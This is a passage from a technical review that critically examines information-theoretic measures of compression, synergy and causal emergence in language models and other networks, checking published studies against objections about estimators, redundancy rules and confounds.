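Conklin and colleagues found that longer labels bring models closer to the diagonal, and suggest that pretraining favours representations of tokens in context. However, rare labels would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the four-token estimates are unreliable, and report that estimates for shorter labels begin to settle by 5,000 samples. But the rule that Nothnagel and Geiger used for counted patterns requires a few hundred examples per label for 100 categories, and most three-token sequences are far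 rarer than that. Estimates based on softmax weights may need fewer examples than those based on counts. The comparison of the 1B, 7B and 32B models used three-token labels, so its result for how close each model came to the limit is less reliable than the changes in single-token information over time.

### Correlation with benchmark scores

The correlation of 0.52 is moderate, and the models differ in many ways. Newer models tend to have had more training on better data, which could raise both their ratio and their scores. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that account for the number of parameters, another possible common cause. But models in the same family share tokenizers and often training data, so the 47 models are not independent tests.

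Conklin had made a cleaner comparison in the thesis, using 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. After further training on specific tasks, a model's accuracy had almost no relation to its overall entropy before that training. The correlations were 0.04 for judging whether a sentence answers a question and −0.15 for judging whether a review is positive, neither statistically significant. However, the share of information devoted to neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on the first task. These results suggest that the kind of information a representation keeps may matter more than the amount, although they involve different quantities from those in the 2026 ratio.

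The 2026 results partly support this reading. Models that devoted a larger share of their information to context, and a smaller share to the current token alone, scored better. The highest correlation in the table is for preference, where the better models had more information, not less. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred responses in their dataset are often the more correct or relevant ones, which may explain the correlation. A model that can tell good answers from bad ones should do well on benchmarks, and its activations for the two are likely to differ.

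The relation also depends on the benchmark. Scores for following precise instructions, such as keeping to a word limit, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ratio, but 0.39 with preference information.

Changing how a model is trained gives more direct evidence about causes than comparing finished models. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* presents an algorithm that alternates between memorization and compression phases. When used to pretrain GPT-2, the algorithm halved an entropy measure of the representations and improved the prediction loss by 4.8 percent. This suggests that deliberately compressing representations can help a language model. But some other effect of the changed training may have produced the gain, and the result doesn't establish that the compression in ordinary pretraining also helps.

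### A check with a different measure

No independent group appears to have repeated the soft-entropy measurements. The closest comparison is with Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They studied checkpoints of OLMo2 and Pythia using effective rank, which measures how many directions the activations spread across. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction, the effective rank is

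exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 2. If one has 90 percent of the variance, it drops to about 1.4. The calculation has no temperature or bin width. It assumes the average activation has been subtracted, so a component shared by all the vectors does not affect the result.

Li and colleagues found that the effective rank changed in three phases. It collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. This supports the view that representations in large models expand and then contract, and that the pattern does not depend on using soft entropy as the measure. However, Li and colleagues saw the same phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, including sizes at which Conklin and colleagues reported poor compression or continued expansion.

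Effective rank summarizes variance, so it can fall while the model still uses the directions with less variance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo2 7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 97 to 16 percent. When they removed only those ten, accuracy stayed at 97 percent.

They also reproduced the sequence in a small linear model that they could analyse mathematically. Common tokens separated first. Rare tokens separated later and reused directions that were already strong, so the variance became concentrated in those directions. The final contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common, when there were at least as many neurons as tokens, or when squared error replaced the usual prediction loss. This explanation needs neither saturated neurons nor diffusion from random batches. It remains to be tested on full transformers.

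The contraction coincided with large gains on factual questions, but Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. They also found that, in later training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model then solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256.

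### The two phases in recent accounts

Conklin and colleagues (2026) present the earlier dispute as more favourable to the theory than it was. They write that their single-token results agree with the 2017 findings on MNIST, but the 2017 paper had no information plane for MNIST. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted information planes only for two artificial tasks, one with 12 points on a sphere and the other with a rule called a committee machine.

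Conklin and colleagues also mistakenly say that Saxe and colleagues linked compression to the activation function "at least in linear networks". The finding came from nonlinear networks, as Spiridonov and colleagues correctly report, and a linear network has no nonlinear activation function to test. The mistake makes the objection seem narrower than it is.

In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) propose that all deep learning consists of fast curve fitting followed by slow compression. They connect this to grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples perfectly. Their evidence comes from a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 96 and on the multiplication table of S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

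On the division task, the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but the network did not generalize fully until about 100,000. Information about the input, I(X;T), began to fall at roughly the same time as performance on new examples began to improve. On the S₅ task, both changes began later, at around 100,000 steps. de Mello Koch and Ghosh conclude that the fall in I(X;T) can be used to measure progress towards generalization.

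The matching times are interesting, but they come from two small tasks, and the paper doesn't describe its method for estimating mutual information. The method matters because the exact value should hardly change. The S₅ table has 14,400 entries, and half of them were in the training set. If each entry is equally likely, a network that gives every training input a different representation retains log₂ 7,200, or about 12.8, bits of information about the input. Given the injectivity results, this is the expected value before, during and after grokking. The fall in the plots therefore probably depends on a choice of bins, noise or some other approximation that readers cannot check. The paper also cites none of the critics who had shown how much such choices matter.

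## Synergy measurements in language models tested against the same objections

In January 2026, Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and seven colleagues reported in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* that language models have a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, where components jointly hold information that none of them holds alone. This claim is about how information is divided among a model's parts, whereas the compression claims were about how much information a layer keeps. Measuring this division requires one more choice in addition to all those that caused trouble in the compression dispute.

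### Four parts and three equations

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, starts with two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target, Y. It splits the information that the sources have about the target into redundancy (Red), information unique to each source (Un₁ and Un₂), and synergy (Syn):

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

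In the earlier exclusive or (XOR) example, a label records whether two coin tosses agree. Each toss alone gives 0 bits of information about the label, and the two together give 1 bit. If no part can be negative, the first two equations make the redundancy and both unique parts zero, so the synergy is 1 bit.

In most cases the equations don't settle the matter, because there are three known quantities and four unknowns. Rearranging them gives

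Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red,

so every bit added to the redundancy also adds a bit to the synergy. Researchers have to choose a rule for one of the four parts, usually the redundancy.

Suppose that Y = X₁ + X₂ + Z, where the two sources and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Together the sources provide ½ log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, of information about Y, and each source alone provides ½ log₂ 1.5, or 0.29 bits. Three published rules divide these amounts differently.

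| Redundancy rule | Redundancy (bits) | Unique to each source (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources have no redundancy | 0 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Dependency constraints (I_dep) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 |

The minimum rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values. It compares how much information the sources carry, without checking whether they carry the same information. Using it here is defensible because both sources help to tell whether Y is high or low, but it is just as defensible to say that independent sources have nothing in common. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that the three known quantities are not enough to choose between such rules, and that the minimum rule gives the most synergy of any rule without negative parts. Every rule without negative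 parts gives at least the 0.21 bits in the top row, so some synergy is certainly present here.

The usual defence of the minimum rule is that several other rules agree with it for normally distributed variables. They include Williams and Beer's own rule, I_min, and a widely used one by Bertschinger and colleagues. Van Santen and colleagues state that this agreement holds only when the target is a single variable.

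### The synergistic core

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which combine information from the current and earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to requests for stories, and had them generate 100 tokens in response to each. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token, so each response gave a series of 100 numbers per head. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they measured experts instead of heads. Experts are parallel blocks within a layer, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

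They then measured how well the current values of two heads predict the values of the same two heads at the next token. This target has two parts, so they needed an extension called integrated information decomposition. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Information that is redundant, unique to one part or synergistic at one moment can take any of these forms at the next. There are 16 such combinations, called atoms, but only 15 equations to solve for them, so the method again needs a redundancy rule.

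The study used two of the atoms, synergy that remains synergy (persistent synergy) and redundancy that remains redundancy. Mediano and colleagues illustrate persistent synergy with two bits that change at random, except that their sum stays even if it starts even and odd if it starts odd. Neither bit predicts anything alone, but the pair has 1 bit of information about its own future, all of it persistent synergy.

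Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each head's values over all the pairs it belonged to, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. The resulting score was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late ones in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Some part of every model must rank highest, so the finding is the location of the core and its consistency across model families.

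Measurements of Pythia-1B checkpoints tested whether the architecture alone produces the pattern. The pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and formed gradually.

They also intervened on the models in three ways:

- They switched off heads or experts one after another and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Starting with the most synergistic changed them more than a random order did.
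- They added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads or experts and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they chose the most synergistic quarter and least when they chose the most redundant one.
- They trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of half. After reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers, training the synergistic half gave better MATH scores than training a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). After supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly.

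Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. A value of 5.0 means that the difference was very consistent, at about five times the spread. If that spread were only half a percentage point, the gain would be about 2.5 points.

### Two oscillators that never interact

The paper's methods section gives I_min as the redundancy rule, while Riedl and Rosas say the study used minimum mutual information. Fernando Rosas co-wrote both papers, so he is well placed to know, but the two descriptions still conflict.

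The difference between the rules would not matter for a single normally distributed target, but the study's target is the future of two heads, for which the rules give different results. Suppose two independent quantities each have a correlation of 0.71 between their successive values. Each has 0.50 bits of information about its own future and none about the other's, so the pair has 1.00 bit about its joint future.

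| Redundancy rule | Redundancy about the joint future (bits) | Synergy about the joint future (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| I_min | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

I_min takes the minimum across sources for each outcome and then averages, so it gives a lower result than the minimum rule whenever the least informative source differs between outcomes. Both measures assign synergy to two unrelated sources.

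Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, made this objection to the minimum rule using two independent oscillators, each of which switches between 0 and 1 at every step. Each oscillator predicts its own next state perfectly, so the pair has 2 bits of information about its future, and the whole predicts no more than the parts do separately. The minimum rule still assigns 1 bit to synergy, the same amount it assigns for the two bits with constant parity. The label is right in the sense that predicting both oscillators requires knowing both, but this is true of any two independent systems.

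Disconnecting the parts of a system can raise its measured synergy. The synergy is zero if the two oscillators always move in step, because either one predicts everything, and 1 bit if they are independent.

Varley's figure counts all the synergy in the present, whether or not it persists. The study used the persistent part, for which the result is even stranger if one applies the minimum rule to every redundancy in the equations. Synergy is the whole minus both parts plus the redundancy. Applying this formula to the future gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit for what the two present states predict jointly, zero for what each predicts alone, and 1 bit for what is redundant between them under the rule. Combining these four results in the same way gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits. The two oscillators therefore have 2 bits of persistent synergy, which equals all their information about the future, and other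 atoms must be negative to balance the sum.

More generally, under this rule two unconnected heads have persistent synergy equal to twice the self-prediction of the less predictable one, and no persistent redundancy. Two heads that behave identically, by contrast, have only redundancy. A high score in the middle layers could therefore mean that the heads there integrate information, or that they behave more independently of one another than heads elsewhere while each stays fairly steady from token to token. Training might well produce the second pattern by making heads specialize, so the Pythia result fits both explanations.

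One could separate them by pairing each head with a head recorded on a different prompt. Such heads cannot interact, so any synergy between them can be subtracted as a baseline. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no comparison of this kind.

The same ambiguity affects the comparison with the brain. In the language models, as in earlier brain studies, the strongest redundancy links formed separate clusters, while the synergy links gave short paths across the whole network. If the heads fall into groups whose members behave alike, redundancy will be high within groups and synergy high between them, which could produce both patterns without any integration. According to Varley, most such studies, including work on human brain recordings, use the minimum rule, so some of the resemblance may come from the shared method.

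Other rules treat independent parts differently. *Decomposing past and future* uses a rule based on which possibilities an observation rules out, and finds that the largest atoms for two independent oscillators are each one's unique information about its own future. Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and recommend showing that results hold under more than one. They did this for their own data with a rule called common change in surprisal. Across 1,053 sets of time series, its values for a revised measure of integrated information had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those from the minimum rule. This is reassuring about the revised measure, but that measure combines several atoms, so the correlation provides little evidence about persistent synergy alone. The synergistic-core study reports results for only one rule.

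Even under a better rule, more synergy does not necessarily mean stronger interaction. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) analyses random walkers, particles that move at random but are coupled to one another. As the coupling strengthens, their synergy, redundancy and total information about the future all fall. Synergy relative to the total rises with the coupling only after an intervention on the system.

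### The estimator and the single number per head

The paper does not state whether it estimated information by assuming normal distributions or by sorting the lengths into categories. It cites the software of Mediano and colleagues, but according to Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid’s documentation!* the Python version handles both continuous and discrete data, so the citation doesn't show which method was used.

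A Gaussian estimate would miss the kind of synergy found in XOR, the usual introductory example, because it uses only the correlations between variables, and for XOR these are all zero. If the two tosses and their outcome are coded as −1 and 1, the Gaussian estimate of the synergy is zero bits, while the true value is 1. Van Santen and colleagues prove that normally distributed variables have no three-way structure beyond what their pairwise relations imply. Synergy in such data is what statisticians call suppression, in which taking one source into account strengthens the relation between the other source and the target.

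With a discrete estimate, the number of categories would matter, as the number of bins did in 2017. A series of 100 tokens has 99 steps from one token to the next. If each length is sorted into two categories, the present and future of two heads have 16 possible combinations, and chance adds about 0.07 bits to the joint information of unrelated series. With four categories, there are 256 combinations, and chance adds about 1.5 bits. Averaging over prompts does not remove this error, because it is always in the same direction. However, it would affect all layers about equally, so it is unlikely to explain a peak in the middle layers.

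The objection that the exact quantity is constant probably applies here too. In the 2017 network, even one neuron distinguished all 4,096 input patterns. The argument behind the injectivity results for language models suggests that the length of one head's output, at full precision, would likewise differ between any two texts. That single number would identify everything the model had read so far, so a second head could add nothing. The exact synergy of every pair of heads would then be zero in every layer, under any rule for dividing information that allows no negative parts. This argument goes beyond the published proofs, which concern whole hidden states. If it is right, the measured synergy, like the measured compression, exists only at the resolution of the estimator.

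A coarse measure can still describe something real about the heads, and a Gaussian estimate has an advantage over fixed bins. It does not change if all of a head's outputs double in length, because correlations don't depend on scale. Growing activations therefore cannot create or hide synergy in the way they affected the tanh and ReLU curves.

Measuring only the length of each head's output also discards most of what the head does. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so a head that switches between them appears unchanged, though it may be passing on entirely different content. Length also partly reflects how a head spreads its attention. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.71, so a head that draws on many different tokens tends to have a shorter output than one that copies from a single token. The study also measures the output before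 the model multiplies it by the weights that determine its effect on the rest of the network. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification and suggest measures that take direction into account.

The decomposition measures only how lengths at one token predict lengths at the next, so it misses the influence that heads in early layers have on heads in later layers within a single token. Two heads may also be related because both respond to the same text, for example to punctuation, without either influencing the other. In the Pythia test, the text may have differed between checkpoints, because the described procedure has each model generate its own response and an untrained model generates gibberish. Running every checkpoint on one fixed text would show whether the pattern depends on what the model writes.

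Finally, Riedl and Rosas point out that the study measures synergy only between pairs of heads, so its results leave out anything that requires three or more.

### Whether depth explains the interventions

This evidence is stronger than that of 2017 mainly because it includes interventions. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed compression during training and inferred what it did, whereas Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues changed the components that their measure had picked out and found the predicted effects on behaviour. They also had a control for architecture and results from several model families, while the 2017 information planes came from small networks on artificial tasks. The score seems to pick out components that matter, regardless of what it measures.

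It remains unclear whether the high-scoring heads matter because of synergy. They are concentrated in the middle layers, so perturbing them mostly damages the middle of the network, while perturbing randomly chosen heads spreads the damage over all layers. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a quarter of the heads is 256. If they were all in the middle, they could fill eight whole layers, whereas a random choice would add noise to about eight of the 32 heads in each layer. Adding noise to eight whole layers could be worse even if synergy played no part.

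The paper does not describe matching heads by layer. To rule out depth as the explanation, one would compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer, or draw as many random heads from each layer as there are synergistic heads in it.

Earlier research does not settle how depth alone would change the effect of damage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which middle layers could be removed with little loss, and one in which early layers contributed more than middle ones. If so, damage to the middle should have been relatively harmless, which counts in favour of the paper's explanation. But the paper also cites studies that found the middle layers especially important for generalization. It suggests that the middle layers matter for complex tasks and seem dispensable on simple ones. This would reconcile the findings, but it would be equally true if the middle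 layers mattered for some reason other than synergy.

Depth could also explain the training result, because training the synergistic half largely means training the middle of the model. The important comparison is with a random half, and that advantage is much less certain than the advantage over the redundant half. With five runs on each side, an approximate 95 percent interval for the g of 1.4 extends from almost zero to 2.8. All of these runs used one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

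The paper explains the difference between the two kinds of training by saying that reinforcement learning promotes generalization and supervised fine-tuning promotes memorization. But the training data also differed, since reinforcement learning used problems from MATH itself and supervised fine-tuning used a different collection, OpenMathInstruct-2. The tests therefore do not show whether the method or the data made the difference.

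None of the interventions changed synergy without also changing other properties of the heads. Goldfeld's team came closer to this in the compression dispute by keeping the weights near orthonormal, which prevented the tight clusters from forming. An equivalent test for synergy would train two otherwise similar models to have different amounts of it and compare their performance.

### What other studies mean by synergy

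Two other decomposition studies use "synergy" to mean different things. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) examines 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. In that study, synergy is information about the model's answer that requires both the image and the text. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) looks for repetition in written reasoning, so its sources are the current step and the steps before it.

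| Study | Sources | Target | Redundancy rule | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Output lengths of two heads | The same two lengths at the next token | I_min in the paper; minimum mutual information according to Riedl and Rosas | Not stated |
| Xiu and colleagues | Averaged image and text embeddings | The model's choice of answer | Bertschinger and colleagues | Trained neural networks |
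| Halder and colleagues | Current and earlier reasoning steps | The final answer | Bertschinger and colleagues | Embeddings sorted into categories |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, a word or a passage. The rule by Bertschinger and colleagues considers every possible relationship between the two sources that preserves each source's own relation to the target. It finds the lowest total information about the target that any of these relationships allows, and counts only the information above that minimum as synergy. For the two unconnected quantities above, the synergy is zero. A finding of synergy in the two later studies therefore cannot confirm or refute the one about attention heads.

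The choice of target matters as much as the rule. Synergy about an answer concerns the task, but synergy between the lengths of two heads' outputs concerns only the heads, so the interventions have to establish its connection to performance. This is awkward for Riedl and Rosas, who cite the study as an example although their criterion for emergence requires synergy about outcomes relevant to the task.

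Xiu and colleagues found less synergy on medical questions, where the models relied more on the text alone, than on tests of general visual reasoning and of whether particular objects are present. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy developed mainly while the model was learning to follow instructions about images. The researchers varied how they averaged the embeddings and treated uncertain answers, and removed the images to see how much accuracy fell. Their estimates still depend on training additional networks on a few thousand examples at most, and on replacing one input with noise to measure the other's contribution.

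Halder and colleagues checked their measure against existing labels. Their index is the redundancy minus a multiple of the unique information or the synergy, whichever is larger. On PRMBench, a dataset that includes reasoning with labelled redundant steps, the index identified those steps with an accuracy more than 10 points higher than simpler measures achieved. Its strong correlation with the length of the reasoning is less informative, because the index for a whole solution counts the repetitive steps, and a longer solution has more steps to count.

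The synergistic-core study has no comparable outside standard for checking which heads integrate information, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. Riedl and Rosas give the fullest later account of its results and describe the core as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. They caution that the minimum rule may not suit data that are not normally distributed, but they do not discuss whether depth could explain the damage.

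## Causal emergence measurements tested against the same objections

AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" to describe interacting attention heads, groups of agents that outperform their members, and people and AI systems that do better together than either does alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers cannot compare such claims, or properly dispute them, without a shared definition. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. Data can refute a claim of emergence in this sense, and the claim does not depend on how performance is scored, whereas the "emergent abilities" that seem to appear suddenly as models grow can be artifacts of the scoring.

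Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the time scale or the redundancy rule. One of their examples shows how much these choices matter. In a study they cite, people with AI help improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas reason that the AI has almost no information of its own about success on these questions, so the gain must be synergy. But if the AI's variable is whether its own answer was right, it is constant across these questions and cannot contribute synergy either. If the variable is whether the person had help, it does carry information about success, because help raised the success rate. The cited study also estimated a decomposition directly and found synergy, which is better evidence than this argument.

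Their advice on estimation covers several problems from the compression dispute. Synergy is calculated by subtracting large estimated quantities from one another, so the errors accumulate, and simple counting inflates the result. They ask researchers to report the sample size, the number of categories and the bias correction, to try a second redundancy rule that can give a different answer, and to compare the result with shuffled data. The checklist does not cover the most basic objection to the 2017 plots, that the exact quantity may be infinite or unable to change.

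Riedl and Rosas also respond to the objection that simpler measures would do, since a full decomposition needs a lot of data and becomes intractable with six or more sources. They agree that simpler measures are useful, and see decomposition mainly as a theory of what those measures capture. Another objection is that attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI pairs are too different to share a theory. They reply that this is an empirical question, to be decided by whether their predictions succeed. These answers make their position easier to accept, but much of the evidence then has to come from the simpler measures.

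### A whole-minus-parts score

One such measure needs no redundancy rule. Let V be a macro variable, a large-scale property computed from the parts X₁, …, Xₙ, such as their average. The score is the information V has about its own future, minus the sum of what each part has about that future:

Ψ = I(V at t; V at t+1) − Σₖ I(Xₖ at t; V at t+1).

For the pair of random bits whose sum always stays even or always stays odd, V is the parity of the sum. V's current value gives 1 bit of information about V's future value, and neither bit alone gives any, so Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit.

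If the system is instead ten copies of a single bit that never changes, and V is their shared value, V again carries 1 bit of information about its future. Each copy also carries that same bit, and the sum counts it ten times, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

A positive score is evidence of synergy because V is computed from the parts, so the parts together carry at least as much information about V's future as V does. If V carries more of this information than the sum of what each part carries alone, some of the information in the parts must be available only from several of them together. Under any decomposition without negative terms, the synergy about V's future is at least Ψ.

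A negative score is not evidence against synergy. If one system contains both the parity pair and the ten copies, and V records the parity and the shared bit, Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8 bits. The parity still carries one bit of synergy, but Ψ is negative because it subtracts the shared bit ten times, once for each copy.

The argument for positive scores also requires the measured V to be a function of the measured parts, and binning can break this condition. Suppose a system has one part, which keeps one of four equally likely values forever, and V equals that value. If the analyst records V in full but sorts the part into two bins, Ψ is 2 − 1 = +1 bit, so the system appears emergent even though it has only one part.

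### Emergence without interaction

Even a correctly measured positive score does not show that the parts influence one another. For example, a system could consist of ten numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and then held fixed, with V recording whether their sum is positive. Over many such draws, V's present value gives 1 bit of information about its future value, because V never changes. The sign of any one number matches the sign of the sum about 60 percent of the time, so it gives about 0.03 bits of information about V's future value. If the numbers are recorded only by sign, Ψ is therefore about 1 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.7 bits, although no number ever affects another.

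The random walkers in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* give the same result for a system that moves. For a large group of walkers that start at their resting positions and do not interact, Ψ for the centre of mass is

½ [ln(τ/(τ − 1)) − 1/τ] nats,

where τ is the later time divided by the earlier one. This is always positive. From step 10 to step 20 it is 0.14 bits, and from step 10 to step 11 it is 1.07 bits, so the size depends heavily on the time scale.

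When springs connect the walkers, Ψ falls. The springs' forces cancel in the average, so the centre of mass predicts its own future exactly as well as before, while each walker now provides more information about where the group is going. Someone who read Ψ as an amount of emergence would conclude that interaction makes the group less emergent. The paper suggests calling the centre of mass "statistically autonomous" instead, because it moves like a free walker.

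In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for the repeated subtraction by adding shared information back. Their first correction adds n − 1 times the information that all n parts share about V's future. For the ten copies, this gives −9 + 9 = 0, the correct value because copies have no synergy. Further corrections add back the information that smaller groups of parts share.

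They tried this on ten simulated birds and on schools of ten fish, with the centre of mass as V.

| System | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated birds, rigid circling | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds, mixture of order and disorder | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fish schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction still needs a redundancy rule, and it uses minimum mutual information, which treats independent parts as redundant. If all the parts are equally informative, the corrected score is V's information about its own future minus one part's information about that future. The score is positive whenever the group average predicts its own future better than one member does. For the ten fixed numbers, it is 0.97 bits, almost the maximum.

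The fish are also a weak test, because nobody knows how much synergy a school of fish has. Sas and colleagues expected a positive score because schooling looks emergent. With the full series of corrections, the rigid flock scored higher than the flock that mixes order and disorder, which they had expected to score highest.

### Continuous variables and deterministic dynamics

Both terms of Ψ are mutual informations, so the objection that exact values can be infinite applies to each. If V is continuous and its next value is an exact function of its present one, the first term is generally infinite. The term for a single part is also infinite if that part alone determines V's next value, but it can be finite if the next value also depends on other parts.

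Two small systems show what binning then does. Each has two numbers that lie between 0 and 1 and never change.

| System | Ψ with bins 1/8 wide (bits) | Ψ with bins 1/1,024 wide (bits) | Exact Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one number, V is that number | −3.0 | −10.0 | Undefined (∞ − 2∞) |
| Two independent numbers, V is their sum | +2.5 | +9.3 | +∞ |

In these systems the bins affect only the size of Ψ, but in others they can also determine its sign. Suppose the second number exceeds the first by a random amount of up to a thousandth, and V is their average. With bins 1/8 wide, the two numbers look like copies, and Ψ is about −3 bits. Once the bins are narrower than about a quarter of a millionth, Ψ is positive, because the average then contains detail that neither number supplies alone. An analyst could therefore find or miss emergence in the same system depending on the bins, just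 as the choice of bins determined whether the 2017 network compressed.

A measure made for language models has a related problem. In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) take the hidden state at the last token of a sequence as the macro variable. They measure the mutual information between its values at one layer and the next, then subtract the average for tokens each fed to the model alone. They call the difference information emergence and interpret it as the model's ability to extract meaning.

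One of their datasets consists of lists such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". The 25 countries give 303,600 ordered lists of four different countries. If the last hidden state identifies the whole list, as the injectivity results imply, its exact information across layers after the first is log₂ 303,600, or 18.2 bits. For a single country, it is log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits. The exact score is therefore the difference, 13.6 bits, in each of those layers for almost any weights, trained or random.

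The same arithmetic explains one of their findings, that the score rose on such lists only when a new item appeared. A new country multiplies the number of possible lists, but the comma after it does not, so the exact score follows this pattern regardless of any understanding in the model. Subtracting an average also makes a positive score almost inevitable. Subtracting the sum over the four countries instead, as Ψ does, would give about −0.4 bits.

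Chen and colleagues also found higher scores in larger models, which the exact value cannot explain. The difference must come from their estimator, a neural network trained to tell matching pairs of hidden states from mismatched ones. It used batches of 300,000, for which the ln N limit on certified information is about 12.6 nats, or 18.2 bits. The exact macro value is about the same. The scores may still reflect how easily a small network can match the states of successive layers, but that is different from extracting meaning.

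### Assuming Gaussian variables

Another way to get finite values is to assume a distribution. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied reinforcement learning agents on tasks ranging from pendulum control to a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They recorded 64 neurons in each agent's policy network and computed causal emergence as the sum of two quantities from integrated information decomposition, which measure what the whole alone predicts about the future of its parts and about its own future.

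They replaced each neuron's values with normally distributed ones of the same rank, then assumed that the activations were jointly Gaussian. After the replacement, 28.53 percent of the neurons still failed a test of normality. Even if all of them had passed, the activations might not have been jointly Gaussian, because variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. Like any Gaussian estimate, theirs would also miss XOR-type synergy. The published formula for the information lacks a logarithm and gives a negative value for uncorrelated variables, though the code may be correct.

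Pigozzi and Levin made the calculation manageable by splitting the neurons into two groups and averaging each group into one number. Neurons in the same group that respond in opposite ways cancel out in the average, so the result describes two broad trends in the network rather than the joint activity of its neurons.

Pigozzi and Levin then tested whether the measure could predict an agent's final reward. In all six environments, its values over the first fifth of training did so better than any single standard measure, such as entropy or autocorrelation. Compared with all the standard measures combined, it did worse in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the combination improved the prediction in three environments. The measure therefore has some practical value as a summary, but the predictions do not establish that it measures emergence or that emergence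 helps an agent learn. Pigozzi and Levin also say that their results cannot establish causality.

### Groups of language-model agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) includes checks that go well beyond those of 2017. Groups of ten agents played a game in which each agent proposed a whole number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or each other's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so a group does better when its members behave differently from one another.

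Riedl randomly assigned groups to three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two bins. He used the group's total error as the macro variable V. Besides Ψ, he computed the synergy between pairs of agents about their joint future and the information that groups of three had about the next error.

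A result counted only if it exceeded what two kinds of shuffled data produced. The first kind mixed up which agent had made which guess, which destroyed stable roles. The second shifted the agents' sequences in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke the coordination between them. The ten fixed numbers would fail this test despite their high Ψ, because neither kind of shuffling changes their score.

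The comparison matters more because the games were short, and some of the additional analyses used only the first 10 or 15 rounds. When each agent's data are sorted into two bins, a pair of agents has four possible joint states in each round. Fifteen rounds give 14 steps from one round to the next, and with so few, chance alone adds nearly half a bit to the measured information between successive joint states, by the usual approximation. Riedl used estimators that reduce this bias, and repeated the analysis with three bins and with different macro variables and baselines.

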